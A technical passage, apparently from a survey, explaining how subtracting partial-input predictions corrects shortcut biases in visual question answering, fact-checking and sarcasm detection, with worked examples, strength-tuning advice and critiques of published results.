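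Other teams also treat important words as incidental. Yang and colleagues list "good" among the context words that mislead a sentiment model, although the word often does indicate a positive opinion. Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues blame the word "beautiful" for a model's failure to recognise "what a beautiful eclipse!" as sarcastic. The word may well have misled the model, but the sarcasm also depends on it.

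Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts can introduce new biases, that attention scores do not always identify the incidental regions, and that errors at this stage carry through to the corrected prediction. Two of the teams measured how much the choice of words to mask matters. Yang and colleagues compared four ways of masking on MOSEI, using five models. Masking the meaningful words gave F1 scores 0.7 to 1.1 points higher than masking random words and 0.8 to 1.2 points higher than masking none, but only 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than masking every word, which leaves no context words to measure. Even with every word masked, the corrected models scored 1.0 to 1.7 points above the uncorrected ones, so most of the improvement did not depend on finding the incidental words. Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues found a similar pattern in sarcasm detection, where masking the chosen words gave accuracy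 about 0.3 points higher than masking every word.

Masking also works only if the shortcut lies in the part that remains. In "What colour are the bananas?", the word that suggests yellow is "bananas", which is also the most meaningful word. Masking it leaves "What colour are the [MASK]?", which still calls for a colour but no longer suggests yellow. Subtracting the prediction for this masked question would therefore leave the shortcut in place. A question-only prediction captures the shortcut, but it also captures the legitimate clue. Masking is better suited to FEVER, where "did not" is a frequent giveaway. Those words remain when names, dates and events are masked, and they reveal nothing about whether a claim is true without the rest of the sentence.

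### Blank inputs that are unlike the training data

When part of an input is blanked out, the model's prediction may reflect the blank itself. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives an example in which hiding any small part of a photograph made image classifiers choose the wrong class. The classifiers seemed to respond to the pattern of hidden patches instead of the visible parts of the image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses a partly hidden photograph of a flatworm that a classifier labelled a crossword puzzle, a plausible label for a picture covered in blank patches. A correction based on such a prediction would subtract an error that the masking caused and that was not in the full-input prediction.

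The kind of blank affects the prediction. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) tested an older type of image classifier and found that its predictions were more stable with grey patches than with black ones, and most stable when the masking also applied to the network's internal layers. Hiding random patches reduced accuracy faster than hiding the most important regions first, even though the random patches contained less important information.

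*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) lists several more realistic options, such as averaging the model's output over many plausible replacements or having a second model fill in realistic content. It warns that these methods are often complex and can introduce distortions of their own. The filled-in content may also suggest an answer, which is a particular problem when the goal is to learn what the model predicts without the removed content.

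These experiments used image classifiers. Newer vision-language models may handle blanks better, but LLaVA still answered text-only questions worse than the language model it is built on. Masked text may cause a similar problem. BERT was trained partly to predict words hidden behind [MASK], so its training included the symbol, but not sentences with most of their words missing. For models trained only to continue text, the symbol may have been rare in the training data, and they may process it as ordinary text.

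*Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (2026) avoids blanks. Its method, SIRA, gives the model the complete input and lets the early layers process it normally. From a chosen layer onwards, a second copy of the calculation can no longer draw on the image directly, so its predictions depend mostly on the text. This way, the model never receives an unfamiliar input. But the early layers have already mixed some information from the image into the representation of the text, so the second prediction is not truly text-only. Subtracting it may remove some of the visual evidence that the correction is meant to strengthen. Other methods for generated text deliberately use a damaged image or a misleading instruction as the second input.

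An operator who uses blanks can check them by making the component-only prediction with two or three kinds, such as a grey image, an average image and an unrelated photograph. If the preferred answer changes with the kind of blank, the prediction depends more on the blank than on the remaining component.

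## Rules for combining the predictions, and how to set their strength

A formula combines the model's full-input and component-only predictions into one score per answer. Most methods subtract either probabilities or logits. The two rules often choose the same answer, but they treat unlikely answers very differently, and a given value of α has a different effect in each.

### Subtracting probabilities

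MID, the method from Wu and colleagues, subtracts probabilities:

corrected score = p_full − α × p_image − β × p_text

For each answer, p_full is the model's probability given the whole input, p_image given only the image context, and p_text given only the text context. The numbers α and β are the correction strengths for the image and the text.

Suppose a post is not sarcastic, but the model gives "sarcastic" 55% when it receives the whole post. The image alone favours neither label, and the text alone gives "sarcastic" 80%. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, these invented figures lead to the right answer:

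| | Non-sarcastic | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Full input | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Minus 0.4 × image only (0.50, 0.50) | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Minus 0.2 × text only (0.20, 0.80) | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Corrected score | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The image-only prediction makes no difference here, because it lowers both scores equally. The text-only prediction favours "sarcastic" by 0.60, so subtracting a fifth of it removes 0.12 from that label's lead, which was 0.10. Any β above about 0.17 would have reversed the prediction. The calculation doesn't depend on which label is right, so if the post had been sarcastic, the same subtraction would have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

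The corrected scores are no longer probabilities, because they add up to 1 − α − β (0.40 in this case) and some can be negative. If an answer has a probability of 5% with the full input and 90% with the text alone, subtracting 0.2 times the text-only prediction leaves 0.05 − 0.18 = −0.13. Negative scores are a problem only if the operator needs a confidence level as well as the highest-scoring answer, for example to send doubtful cases to a person.

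Dividing each score by their sum gives 52.5% and 47.5% in the example, but at higher strengths it can reverse the answer. With α and β both at 1, the scores would be −0.25 and −0.75, which still favour "non-sarcastic". Their sum is −1, so dividing by it gives 0.25 and 0.75, which favour the other label.

Another option is to treat the scores as logits and convert them to probabilities. This always gives valid probabilities, but it makes the model look unsure. At strengths of 0.4 and 0.2, two labels' scores can differ by at most 1.6, so no label can get a probability above 83%. Wang and colleagues' method for ordering events ends with temperature scaling, which adjusts how concentrated the probabilities are so that the model's confidence better matches its accuracy.

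### Subtracting logits

Methods for generated text usually subtract logits:

corrected score = (1 + α) × full − α × partial

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *CONCOR* that the combining rule can be written as full + α × (full − partial), which adds to the full-input prediction a multiple of its difference from the partial-input prediction. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* that α is commonly 1, which gives 2 × full − partial.

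The rule differs from the simple formula used for the green bananas, full − α × partial, mainly in scale. Dividing every score by 1 + α leaves the ranking unchanged and gives full − α/(1 + α) × partial. An α of 1 in the new rule therefore produces the same ranking as 0.5 in the old one, and 3 the same as 0.75. No value of α in the new rule corresponds to subtracting the whole partial prediction. For the bananas, the new rule with α = 1 gives "green" 4.7 and "yellow" 4.0. The answer is still "green", but its lead of 0.7 is twice the earlier 0.35, so the model appears more confident.

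The rule also corrects the sarcasm example using just the text-only prediction. Log-probabilities can replace logits because the two differ by the same amount for every answer.

| | Non-sarcastic | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Log of full-input probability | −0.80 | −0.60 |
| Log of text-only probability | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| Corrected, α = 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.67 |
| Corrected, α = 1 | 0.01 | −0.97 |

Converting the scores back to probabilities gives "non-sarcastic" 51% with α = 0.2 and 73% with α = 1. Negative scores are fine here because logits can be any number.

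Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, as *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) explains, so subtracting logits is equivalent to dividing probabilities. The probability rule therefore responds to the difference between two probabilities, and the logit rule to their ratio. This matters most for unlikely answers:

| Answer | Full input | Text only | Probability rule, β = 0.5 | Logit rule, α = 1 |
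|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0.30 | 30% |
| B | 39% | 39.99% | 0.19 | 19% |
| C | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01 | 51% |

The probability rule barely changes C's score, but the logit rule chooses C, even though C had a 1% chance with the full input, because its chance with the text alone was a hundred times smaller. To prevent this, methods for generated text usually apply a plausibility cut-off, which discards very unlikely answers before the correction is applied.

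For any two answers, the effect of the logit rule depends only on their margins:

corrected margin = full margin + α × (full margin − partial margin)

The correction helps the right answer only if that answer's margin over the wrong one is larger with the full input than with the partial input, though both answers' scores may rise. Chen and colleagues tested a method called AvisC, which alters the model's representation of the image for the second prediction. In cases that AvisC corrected, the adjustment raised the right object's logit by 17.4 on average and the strongest wrong object's by 16.2, a relative gain of 1.3 for the right object.

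### The causal reading

Niu and colleagues justify the subtraction in CF-VQA with causal inference, the study of how to separate causes from associations. The total effect of a treatment is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it. Some of this effect may pass through an intermediate variable, called a mediator, and the rest is direct.

In CF-VQA, the treatment is giving the model a question and an image, and the outcome is the score of an answer. The causal diagram has three routes to the score. One comes from the question alone, one from the image alone, and one from a joint representation of the two, which is the mediator. If Z stands for the score and ∅ for a route without input, then:

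total effect = Z(question, image, joint) − Z(∅, ∅, ∅)

direct effect of the question = Z(question, ∅, ∅) − Z(∅, ∅, ∅)

remaining effect = total effect − direct effect = Z(question, image, joint) − Z(question, ∅, ∅)

The score for an empty input cancels out, so the calculation uses only the full-input and question-only scores. With the earlier banana figures, the remaining effect is 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 for "yellow" and 2.6 − 0.5 = 2.1 for "green", so the answer becomes "green". Niu and colleagues call this remaining effect the total indirect effect. It corresponds to an α of 1 in the simple formula.

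The paper's supplement, *Supplementary Materials for “Counterfactual VQA”*, uses the same framework to describe two older methods, RUBi (from Cadene and colleagues) and Learned-Mixin (from Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer's *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, 2019). Both train with a question-only branch, then discard it and answer test questions with the joint score alone. During training, Learned-Mixin adds a weighted question-only score to the main model's score.

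According to the supplement, this amounts to using the *natural* indirect effect, which is what the joint route adds when the question route is empty. In RUBi, the training score is the joint score multiplied by σ(question score), with the same function σ as in CF-VQA. With the question route empty, the question score becomes a constant *c*, as does the joint score in the blank comparison, and the natural indirect effect is:

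(joint score − *c*) × σ(*c*)

Since *c* is the same for every answer, this ranks the answers exactly as the joint score does. The ranking is also unchanged in Learned-Mixin, where an empty question route only adds a constant.

CF-VQA improves RUBi by keeping the question in both terms, so that the corrected score becomes:

(joint score − *c*) × σ(question score)

For any answer whose joint score is above *c*, a higher question-only score now raises the corrected score. The change therefore restores some of the question's influence, even though its derivation starts by subtracting the question's direct effect. This helps when the question limits the possible answers. For the question "Is this area large or small?", RUBi without the change assigned 36% to "old", 33% to "yes", and only 3% to the right answer, "small". With the change, "small" got 95%. RUBi's accuracy on VQA-CP was also higher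 with the change, which suggests that the original version was discarding useful context along with the shortcut. However, the change made some answers vaguer, such as "vegetables" instead of "peas".

### What the causal diagram assumes

The diagram accurately describes the network, because its designers built it with those three routes, but it doesn't show that the question's direct route carries only the shortcut. The joint route also receives the question, so it may have learned the same association between bananas and yellow, which the subtraction would not remove. The subtraction also leaves in place any shortcut in the image-only route.

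Niu and colleagues also assume that there is no confounder, meaning a hidden factor that influences both the input and the answer. Real datasets often have one. For example, the people who wrote the "Do you see a" questions were looking at the images, so what they noticed affected both the question and the answer.

*Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering* (Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) starts from a different diagram for the same task, in which the right answer is a cause of the question and the image, and the annotator's experience is a hidden confounder. Its theoretical formula removes only the joint route from the second prediction and keeps the image. Its practical formula also removes the image, so it is the same subtraction as in CF-VQA.

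PW-VQA scored 60.3% on VQA-CP, against 55.1% for CF-VQA on the same underlying model. But PW-VQA also combines the three routes' scores with a new formula. On another model, that formula alone raised accuracy on questions with numerical answers from 12.4% to 37.6%, and the full method raised it to 57.7%. Two conflicting diagrams lead to the same subtraction, so the subtraction's success can't show which diagram is right.

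Even the names of the effects depend on the diagram. Niu and colleagues subtract a direct effect and keep an indirect one. Wu and colleagues treat the spurious context as the mediator, so they call what they keep the direct effect. By their definition, measuring that effect would require an input with the meaning intact and the context removed. Instead of making such an input, MID subtracts fractions of the two context-only predictions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the bias adds linearly to the rest of the prediction, which may not hold in a large model.

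### What the subtraction removes, in terms of probability

Clark and colleagues' derivation of their training method also shows what subtracting logits does. Let *a* be the text, *b* the image and *y* the answer. Then p(y | a, b) is the probability of the answer given both, and p(y) is how common the answer is overall. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so each line leaves out factors that are the same for every answer.

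1. Bayes' rule gives p(y | a, b) ∝ p(y | b) × p(a | y, b).
2. Assume that the text and image are independent given the answer, so that anyone who knew the answer would learn nothing about the text from the image. Then p(a | y, b) = p(a | y).
3. Bayes' rule also gives p(a | y) ∝ p(y | a) / p(y).
4. Together, these give p(y | a, b) ∝ p(y | a) × p(y | b) / p(y).

Subtracting the whole text-only logit divides the full-input prediction by p(y | a), leaving p(y | b) / p(y), the image-only prediction adjusted for how common each answer is. This removes everything the text contributed, both sound evidence and shortcuts. Subtracting the whole image-only logit as well would leave only 1 / p(y), which favours the rarest answer.

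For example, suppose the two labels are equally common, the text favours "sarcastic" by 4 to 1, and the image favours it by 1.5 to 1. Together they favour it by 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. Subtracting the whole text-only logit leaves 1.5 to 1, or 60%. This is the better estimate if the 4 to 1 came from a shortcut, but if it came from the meaning of the words, the subtraction has removed good evidence.

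The same problem arises outside text and images. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) subtracts the prediction of a model that receives only the speaker's gender from the prediction of a model that also uses the voice. If depression really is more common in one gender, the subtraction removes that information along with any unfair association.

Under the same assumption, the (1 + α) version of the rule gives p(y | a) × [p(y | b) / p(y)]^(1 + α), so it counts the text's evidence once and the image's evidence 1 + α times. With α = 1, the odds in the example become 4 × 1.5² = 9 to 1, or 90%. The model becomes more confident because the image agrees with the text, but if the evidence from both was sound, counting the image twice makes the model too confident.

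The independence assumption often fails. In the sarcastic post about a happy spring with a picture of winter, for example, neither p(y | a) nor p(y | b) captures the sarcasm. Clark and colleagues call the assumption "too strong" in many cases, and built a test in which it fails. They began each sentence with a marker that usually indicated the label. A marker at the end showed when the first one was random, but their shortcut model could not use this second marker.

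A main model trained with the simple product of the two predictions then overcorrected. When the first marker was random, the model gave the label indicated by that marker an average probability of only 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased model. Learned-Mixin, which learns how much weight to give the shortcut in each case, gave it 34.5%. The experiment tested correction during training, but a fixed correction at inference can overcorrect for the same reason. It subtracts as much when the shortcut has no influence as when the shortcut determines the answer.

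### When the subtraction removes an instruction

The partial prediction can also contain a response that the operator asked for. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied models told to abstain when they could not answer from a photograph. The partial prediction came from a damaged image, which usually made the models respond more strongly to this instruction. Subtracting that prediction therefore made them less likely to abstain.

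Suppose the instruction raises the logit for abstaining by 2 with the original image and by 3 with the damaged one. With α = 1, the correction reduces the increase to 2 × 2 − 3 = 1. Leaving the instruction out of the run with the damaged image makes the increase too large, at 2 × 2 = 4. With this change, one model abstained on about three quarters of all questions, in many cases without justification.

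Zhang and colleagues instead use three predictions:

corrected score = original image with the instruction + α × (original image without it − damaged image without it)

The instruction now adds exactly 2, whatever the value of α. The paper shows that no other fixed weights both preserve the instruction's effect and reduce to the usual rule when there is no instruction. It also applies the plausibility cut-off to the prediction made with the instruction, because the usual cut-off often discarded the option to abstain before any subtraction.

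In tests on VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people, the new rule beat every existing method it was compared with on all nine models. The scoring gave credit for both right answers and justified abstentions. Using the damaged image, the new rule led the best of those methods by an average of 7.4 points. An operator who uses the ordinary rule should check what else the two predictions share, such as a required answer format or a safety instruction.

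### Searching for the strength

The usual way to choose α and β is to try different values on labelled validation data held out from training. Wu and colleagues look for the pair of values between 0 and 1 that gives the highest F1 score. They try at most 50 pairs, using Bayesian optimisation to choose each new pair based on the results so far. Yang and colleagues try widely spaced values first, then closer ones around the best. They search once for each dataset and use the same two strengths for all its test inputs.

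For classification, searching over α and β takes little computing power because the model's predictions don't depend on them. The operator can store the predictions and repeat only the subtraction, so even a grid of 10,000 pairs requires no further forward passes. For generated text, stored predictions may not be reusable, because changing α can change an early word and therefore every prediction after it.

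Wu and colleagues also measured accuracy at different values of both strengths for two models without task-specific training. Qwen2-VL-7B did best near α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, while InternVL2.5-4B did best with α between 0.1 and 0.4 and β between 0.3 and 0.5, so the best settings for one model can't simply be copied to another. Accuracy could fall when a strength was as high as 1, which they attribute to removing real evidence along with the bias.

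The paper is inconsistent about which strength applies to which input. In its main formula and the caption of the accuracy map, α applies to the image and β to the text, but the accompanying appendix text reverses them. The best setting for Qwen2-VL-7B may therefore be 0.4 for the image and 0.2 for the text, or the reverse. In the worked example, the reverse would give scores of 0.27 and 0.13, so the correct answer would still score higher, by a larger margin. Anyone reusing these numbers should test both settings.

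Small differences between settings may be due to chance. The sarcasm dataset has 2,410 validation posts, so a difference of 0.3 points in accuracy is about seven posts. A wide range of strengths that all work well is more reassuring than a single high point.

Before raising the strength, the operator should also check how often the subtraction moves the scores in the right direction. Chen and colleagues did this with 2,000 photographs, asking LLaVA-1.5-7B to pick the object present from five options. The model scored 71.1% without correction. The four methods they compared differ in how they make the second prediction:

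| Second prediction | Scores moved towards the right answer | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image representation (AvisC) | 98.3% of questions | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| Misleading instruction (ICD) | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Only the least informative parts of the image (SID) | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| Noisy image (VCD) | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |

A higher α makes every adjustment larger, including the harmful ones. It helped the two methods whose adjustments were nearly always in the right direction and hurt the other two. The size of the adjustments also matters. At α = 1, SID corrected 288 wrong answers but made 81 right ones wrong, while ICD corrected 135 and made only 8 wrong.

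CF-VQA has no α to search for, but its constant *c* also controls how strong the subtraction is. In the version that adds the three routes' scores, the subtraction stops working if *c* is very high, because the question-only scores all approach zero. It has its greatest effect when *c* is very low, because the differences between the question-only scores remain. With the question scores used earlier to illustrate *c*, "yellow" still leads "green" by 1.5 when *c* is −10. The supplement wrongly claims that the subtraction also stops working at very low values, because it replaces all the question-only scores with one large negative constant and so ignores these differences.

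### When deployment differs from the tuning data

A search on validation data finds the correction strength that suits that data. It tends to give a weak correction if the validation cases come from the same source as the training cases, because the shortcut still works there, and a strong one if they come from a test built to defeat the shortcut.

The banana example shows how the best strength depends on the data. Suppose 80% of the bananas in the tuning data are yellow and the rest green, and the question-only prediction matches these shares. Suppose also that yellow bananas look the same in both settings, as do green ones, and only their shares change. By Bayes' rule, the right adjustment is to divide the full-input probability of each colour by its old share and multiply it by its new one. In the simple formula, full − α × partial, this corresponds to:

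α = 1 − log(new odds) / log(old odds)

The odds are the share of yellow bananas divided by the share of green ones, so the old odds are 4.

| Yellow bananas in deployment | Best α |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0 |
| 67% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 2 |

Choosing α is therefore partly a guess about how common each answer will be in deployment. If answer frequencies stay the same as in training, it's best to make no correction. If the shortcut is reversed, as in VQA-CP, the best α may be above 1, which a search between 0 and 1 can't find. The (1 + α) rule can't make a correction that strong either, since it never subtracts the whole partial prediction. The probability rule has the same problem, though these exact figures don't apply to it.

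Choosing a version of CF-VQA by its accuracy on ordinary validation data would have meant picking the worst one for the changed conditions of the test set. The supplement reports the accuracy of four versions on the test set and on 8,000 examples held out from the VQA-CP training data. The version with the highest held-out accuracy, 65.5%, had the lowest test accuracy, 49.7%, while the version with the lowest held-out accuracy, 57.9%, had the highest test accuracy, 55.1%.

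Many researchers have avoided this problem by tuning on the test set. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) reports that VQA-CP has no official validation set and that, for almost all methods, researchers choose between models using its test set. The published scores therefore show how well a method can do when its designers know in advance how the data will change, which an operator usually doesn't know.

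One version of Learned-Mixin adds a penalty that makes the main model rely less on the shortcut. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they set the size of this penalty using the test set, because they had no suitable validation data. In the comparison by Niu and colleagues, the penalty raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 48.8% to 52.0% but lowered it on the standard test from 63.3% to 56.4%.

Clark and colleagues suggest tuning the strength on data with a change similar, but not identical, to the expected one. For fact-checking, this could be a symmetric set like the one Schuster and colleagues built for FEVER. An operator can then test each strength on both that set and ordinary cases. If nobody knows how common the shortcut will be in deployment, the safer choice is a strength that improves results on the symmetric set without much loss on ordinary cases. Once the system is in use, a small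 labelled sample of real cases can show whether the answer frequencies have changed enough to justify retuning the strength.

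## What the correction gains in classification tasks

The same correction can raise accuracy on one test set and lower it on another. Relying on a shortcut helps a model on a test set collected in the same way as the training data, because that test set contains the same shortcut, but hurts it on a test set where the shortcut fails. An operator needs both results to know how much accuracy a correction gains and loses.

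In *Learning from others' mistakes*, BERT scored 85.6% on FEVER's ordinary development set and 55.1% on the symmetric one. Training BERT together with a small, weak model, so that BERT learned less from cases the weak model could already answer, raised symmetric accuracy to 60.0% but lowered ordinary accuracy to 82.0%. A milder version of the training scored 57.9% on the symmetric set and 85.3% on the ordinary one. The choice of model therefore depends on the test set, since the first version scored highest on the symmetric set and the original model on the ordinary one.

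Such losses were common in early work on retraining. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) found that two earlier methods, including Learned-Mixin, lowered ordinary accuracy in most of its experiments. The size of the loss depended on the shortcut. Learned-Mixin lost little accuracy when it targeted words shared by the two sentences of a language-inference example, but a lot when it targeted giveaway words in the hypothesis. The paper's own method avoided the loss on ordinary FEVER, where it gained 0.6 points.

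### Visual question answering

Niu and colleagues tested CF-VQA on VQA-CP, which breaks the shortcut, and on VQA v2, the standard test, which keeps it. They trained a separate copy of each model for each dataset. The table gives accuracy before and after the correction for the version of CF-VQA that did best on VQA-CP, applied to two older models:

| Model and test set | All questions | Yes or no | Number | Other |
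|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, VQA-CP | 39.7% → 53.6% | 42.3% → 91.2% | 11.9% → 13.0% | 46.1% → 45.0% |
| S-MRL, VQA-CP | 38.5% → 55.1% | 42.9% → 90.6% | 12.8% → 21.5% | 43.2% → 45.6% |
| UpDn, VQA v2 | 63.5% → 63.5% | 81.2% → 82.5% | 42.1% → 44.0% | 55.7% → 54.3% |

The correction lowered S-MRL's overall accuracy on VQA v2 from 63.1% to 60.9% but did not lower the other model's accuracy.

Nearly all of the gain on VQA-CP came from yes-or-no questions. With the correction, UpDn answered 91.2% of them correctly on VQA-CP but only 82.5% on VQA v2, where the training patterns still hold. Better use of the image would not explain a higher score on the test that is supposed to be harder. A likelier explanation is that the correction exploits the reversal of answer frequencies between training and test. Suppose "yes" is right for 80% of a certain type of question in training and for 20% in the test.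 A model that ignored the image and always gave the less common training answer would be right 80% of the time. Subtracting the question-only score pushes the model toward that answer. On questions with many possible answers, the gains were small or negative, because weakening the usual answer does not reveal which of the others is right.

Some of the improvement over the original models came from training with extra branches rather than from the subtraction. Niu and colleagues measured the two effects separately. Their own run of UpDn scored 37.7% on VQA-CP. Training with the branches and then dropping them raised the score to 47.3%, and keeping them for the subtraction raised it to 53.6%. The subtraction accounted for 6.3 of the 15.9 points gained. Across three models and two formulas for combining the branches, it added between 1.8 and 6.8 points.

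The second formula scored lower on VQA-CP, with 49.7% for UpDn and 51.3% for S-MRL. But on VQA v2 it scored 63.7% and 62.5% respectively, so S-MRL lost 0.6 points there, compared with 2.2 under the first formula.

Methods that generated new training examples did better on VQA-CP, reaching up to 61.7% accuracy, and the best of them answered about half of the number questions correctly. Niu and colleagues set these methods aside because they change the answer frequencies in training, which VQA-CP was designed to hold fixed. Setting them aside is fair when comparing methods, but an operator who can obtain more data can still use them.

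### Fact-checking

Xu and colleagues tested CLEVER, their claim-only correction, on three sets derived from FEVER. One is an adversarial set of claims written to fool fact-checking systems. Another is a hard set of the development-set claims that a claim-only model mislabels.

| Test set | Claims | BERT | BERT with CLEVER | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 717 | 72.08% | 84.73% | 12.65 |
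| Adversarial | 766 | 61.93% | 68.34% | 6.41 |
| Hard | 3,317 | 78.05% | 90.17% | 12.12 |

BERT's 72% on the symmetric set is not comparable with the 55% above, because Xu and colleagues left out the label for claims with too little evidence, so there were two possible labels instead of three. They also report each gain as a percentage of BERT's score, which makes the adversarial gain 10.35%. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), gives this gain as "around 10 points", apparently a misreading of the percentage as points.

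The symmetric result is the strongest of the three because the claim alone reveals almost nothing about the right label in that set. A gain there suggests that the evidence determined more of the answers once the correction removed the claim's influence. On the adversarial set, CLEVER clearly beat plain BERT, but its lead over the best retraining method, which scored 67.21%, was smaller than that method's spread between runs (1.69 points).

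The hard set favours CLEVER by design, because it contains only claims that a claim-only model gets wrong. With two labels, such a model must score the wrong label higher on these claims, so subtracting its scores always moves the result towards the right label. A large enough correction strength would give 100% accuracy even if the main model had learned nothing. This holds exactly if the same claim-only model selects the claims and supplies the subtracted scores, and roughly if the two models are similar. Also, 2,638 of the set's 3,317 claims are refuted, so always answering "refuted" would score 79.5%, slightly more than BERT did. Xu and colleagues used the same method to make their hard sets for claims that need several pieces of evidence and for claims from real fact-checking websites, so CLEVER's lead on those sets has the same weakness.

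They don't report results on the ordinary FEVER development set, where a drop in accuracy would be most likely to appear. The hard set is about 20% of that set, so the claim-only model was right about the other 80%. On all of those claims, the subtraction reduces the right label's lead.

One of the paper's examples shows how this could go wrong. For the claim about the electric chair, the claim-only model gave "supported" a probability of 98%, and the full model gave it 89%. CLEVER correctly changed the answer to "refuted", with 54%. The figures match a correction strength of 1, at which CLEVER chooses the label whose probability is higher with the evidence than without it. If a true claim had produced the same two predictions, CLEVER would have labelled it "refuted", even though both models favoured the right label.

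A claim-only model also misses shortcuts in the evidence. *Causal Walk* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) reports one in PolitiHop, a dataset of political claims that must be checked against several sentences. A sentence stating that Facebook had flagged the post appears 85 times in the training data, mostly with false claims. A model can learn to answer "refuted" whenever it sees this sentence, and subtracting a claim-only score does not correct this.

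*Dual-Debias* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer correction for fact-checking that uses two branches and adjusts its strength using a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It aims to remove the shortcut but keep useful information in the claim. The correction beat existing methods on PolitiHop, on the Chinese dataset CHEF, and on a symmetric version of each. These results support practical use better than the CLEVER results do, because the gains on symmetric data did not come with worse results than rival methods on ordinary data.

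### Sarcasm and sentiment

The gains are much smaller for posts with pictures. TFCD corrects for the influence of the text and for the model's general preference among labels. Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues applied it to five older sarcasm detectors. Accuracy rose by 1.1 to 1.3 points on the MMSD dataset and by 0.9 to 1.2 points on MMSD2.0, a version without hashtags and other giveaways. On two sentiment datasets, TFCD raised the accuracy of two other models by 0.9 to 1.4 points when the only labels were positive and negative.

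Wu and colleagues compared TFCD with MID, which also corrects for the image, on two newer models from 2024. They first fine-tuned both models, meaning that they trained them further on the task. For sentiment, they used MVSA-Multi, a set of Twitter posts labelled positive, neutral or negative, and replaced TFCD with the similar MCIS. The table gives averages over five runs and the spread between runs:

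| Task and measure | Model | No correction | Text-based correction | MID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, accuracy | Qwen2-VL | 86.74 ± 0.29 | 87.55 ± 0.35 | 87.68 ± 0.51 |
| Sarcasm, accuracy | InternVL2.5 | 85.76 ± 0.57 | 85.96 ± 0.34 | 86.34 ± 0.59 |
| Sentiment, accuracy | Qwen2-VL | 69.79 ± 0.44 | 71.02 ± 0.47 | 71.46 ± 0.87 |
| Sentiment, accuracy | InternVL2.5 | 71.02 ± 0.35 | 71.08 ± 0.54 | 71.52 ± 0.95 |
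| Sentiment, macro-F1 | Qwen2-VL | 61.15 ± 0.71 | 60.35 ± 0.58 | 60.68 ± 0.93 |
| Sentiment, macro-F1 | InternVL2.5 | 58.37 ± 1.36 | 59.23 ± 0.81 | 60.20 ± 1.24 |

MID improves Qwen2-VL's sarcasm detection by 0.94 points, or about 23 of the 2,409 test posts. If the spreads are standard deviations and the runs are independent, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of about 0.26 points. The gain is more than three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For InternVL2.5, the gain is 0.58 points with a standard error of 0.37, which could easily be due to chance.

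The added benefit of correcting for the image is even less certain. MID beat TFCD by 0.13 points with Qwen2-VL and by 0.38 with InternVL2.5, and neither difference is much larger than its standard error. The same is true of MID's lead over MCIS in sentiment accuracy. These figures support correcting Qwen2-VL's predictions, but they don't show that correcting for the image is worth the extra prediction it requires.

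The sentiment results also depend on the measure. MID raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy by 1.67 points but lowered its macro-F1 by 0.47. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each label, so the rarest label counts as much as the most common one. Of the 1,791 test posts, 1,177 are positive and 151 are negative, so a model that always answered "positive" would be right 65.7% of the time. The higher accuracy and lower macro-F1 suggest that the correction helped with common labels and did some harm to a rare one. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, but the higher accuracy is not evidence of a gain for an operator who mainly wants to find negative posts.

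A similar shift occurred in sarcasm detection with Qwen2-VL, where the correction made the model less likely to label a post sarcastic. Its "sarcastic" labels were right more often (83.1% of the time, up from 81.1%), but it found slightly fewer of the sarcastic posts (89.5%, down from 90.5%).

Raising the score threshold for calling a post sarcastic can produce a similar shift without any component-only prediction. Part of TFCD does much the same, because subtracting its empty-input prediction is a fixed adjustment. With the best of the five older detectors, this part alone raised accuracy on MMSD from 88.29% to 88.91%, about half of the full gain. Neither paper compares its method with tuning that threshold on the same validation data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on finding a shortcut.

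The results without fine-tuning raise the same doubt. MID increased Qwen2-VL's accuracy at detecting sarcasm from 71.94% to 73.22%, a larger gain than after fine-tuning. On MVSA-Multi, it increased accuracy from 67.95% to 69.12% and macro-F1 from 49.28 to 51.41. The model had not yet been trained for the task on these datasets, so it had less chance to learn that "weather" goes with sarcasm. Some of the gain must therefore come from elsewhere, such as correcting habits from its general training or a poor initial balance between the labels.

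Wu and colleagues retrained Qwen2-VL with wrong labels for incidental content. This version scored slightly higher than MID on sarcasm (88.13%) and slightly lower on sentiment (70.79%), so neither approach was clearly better on these tasks.

None of these sarcasm and sentiment tests uses data on which the shortcut fails. Wu and colleagues used the official split of MMSD2.0 and divided MVSA-Multi at random, so the same word and image patterns should appear in training and testing. Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues leave tests on differently distributed data to future work. A suitable test would not be hard to make. It could pair sincere posts about the weather with sarcastic ones, and pair sincere and sarcastic posts that show ceramic mugs.

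### Images without their backgrounds, and steps of reasoning

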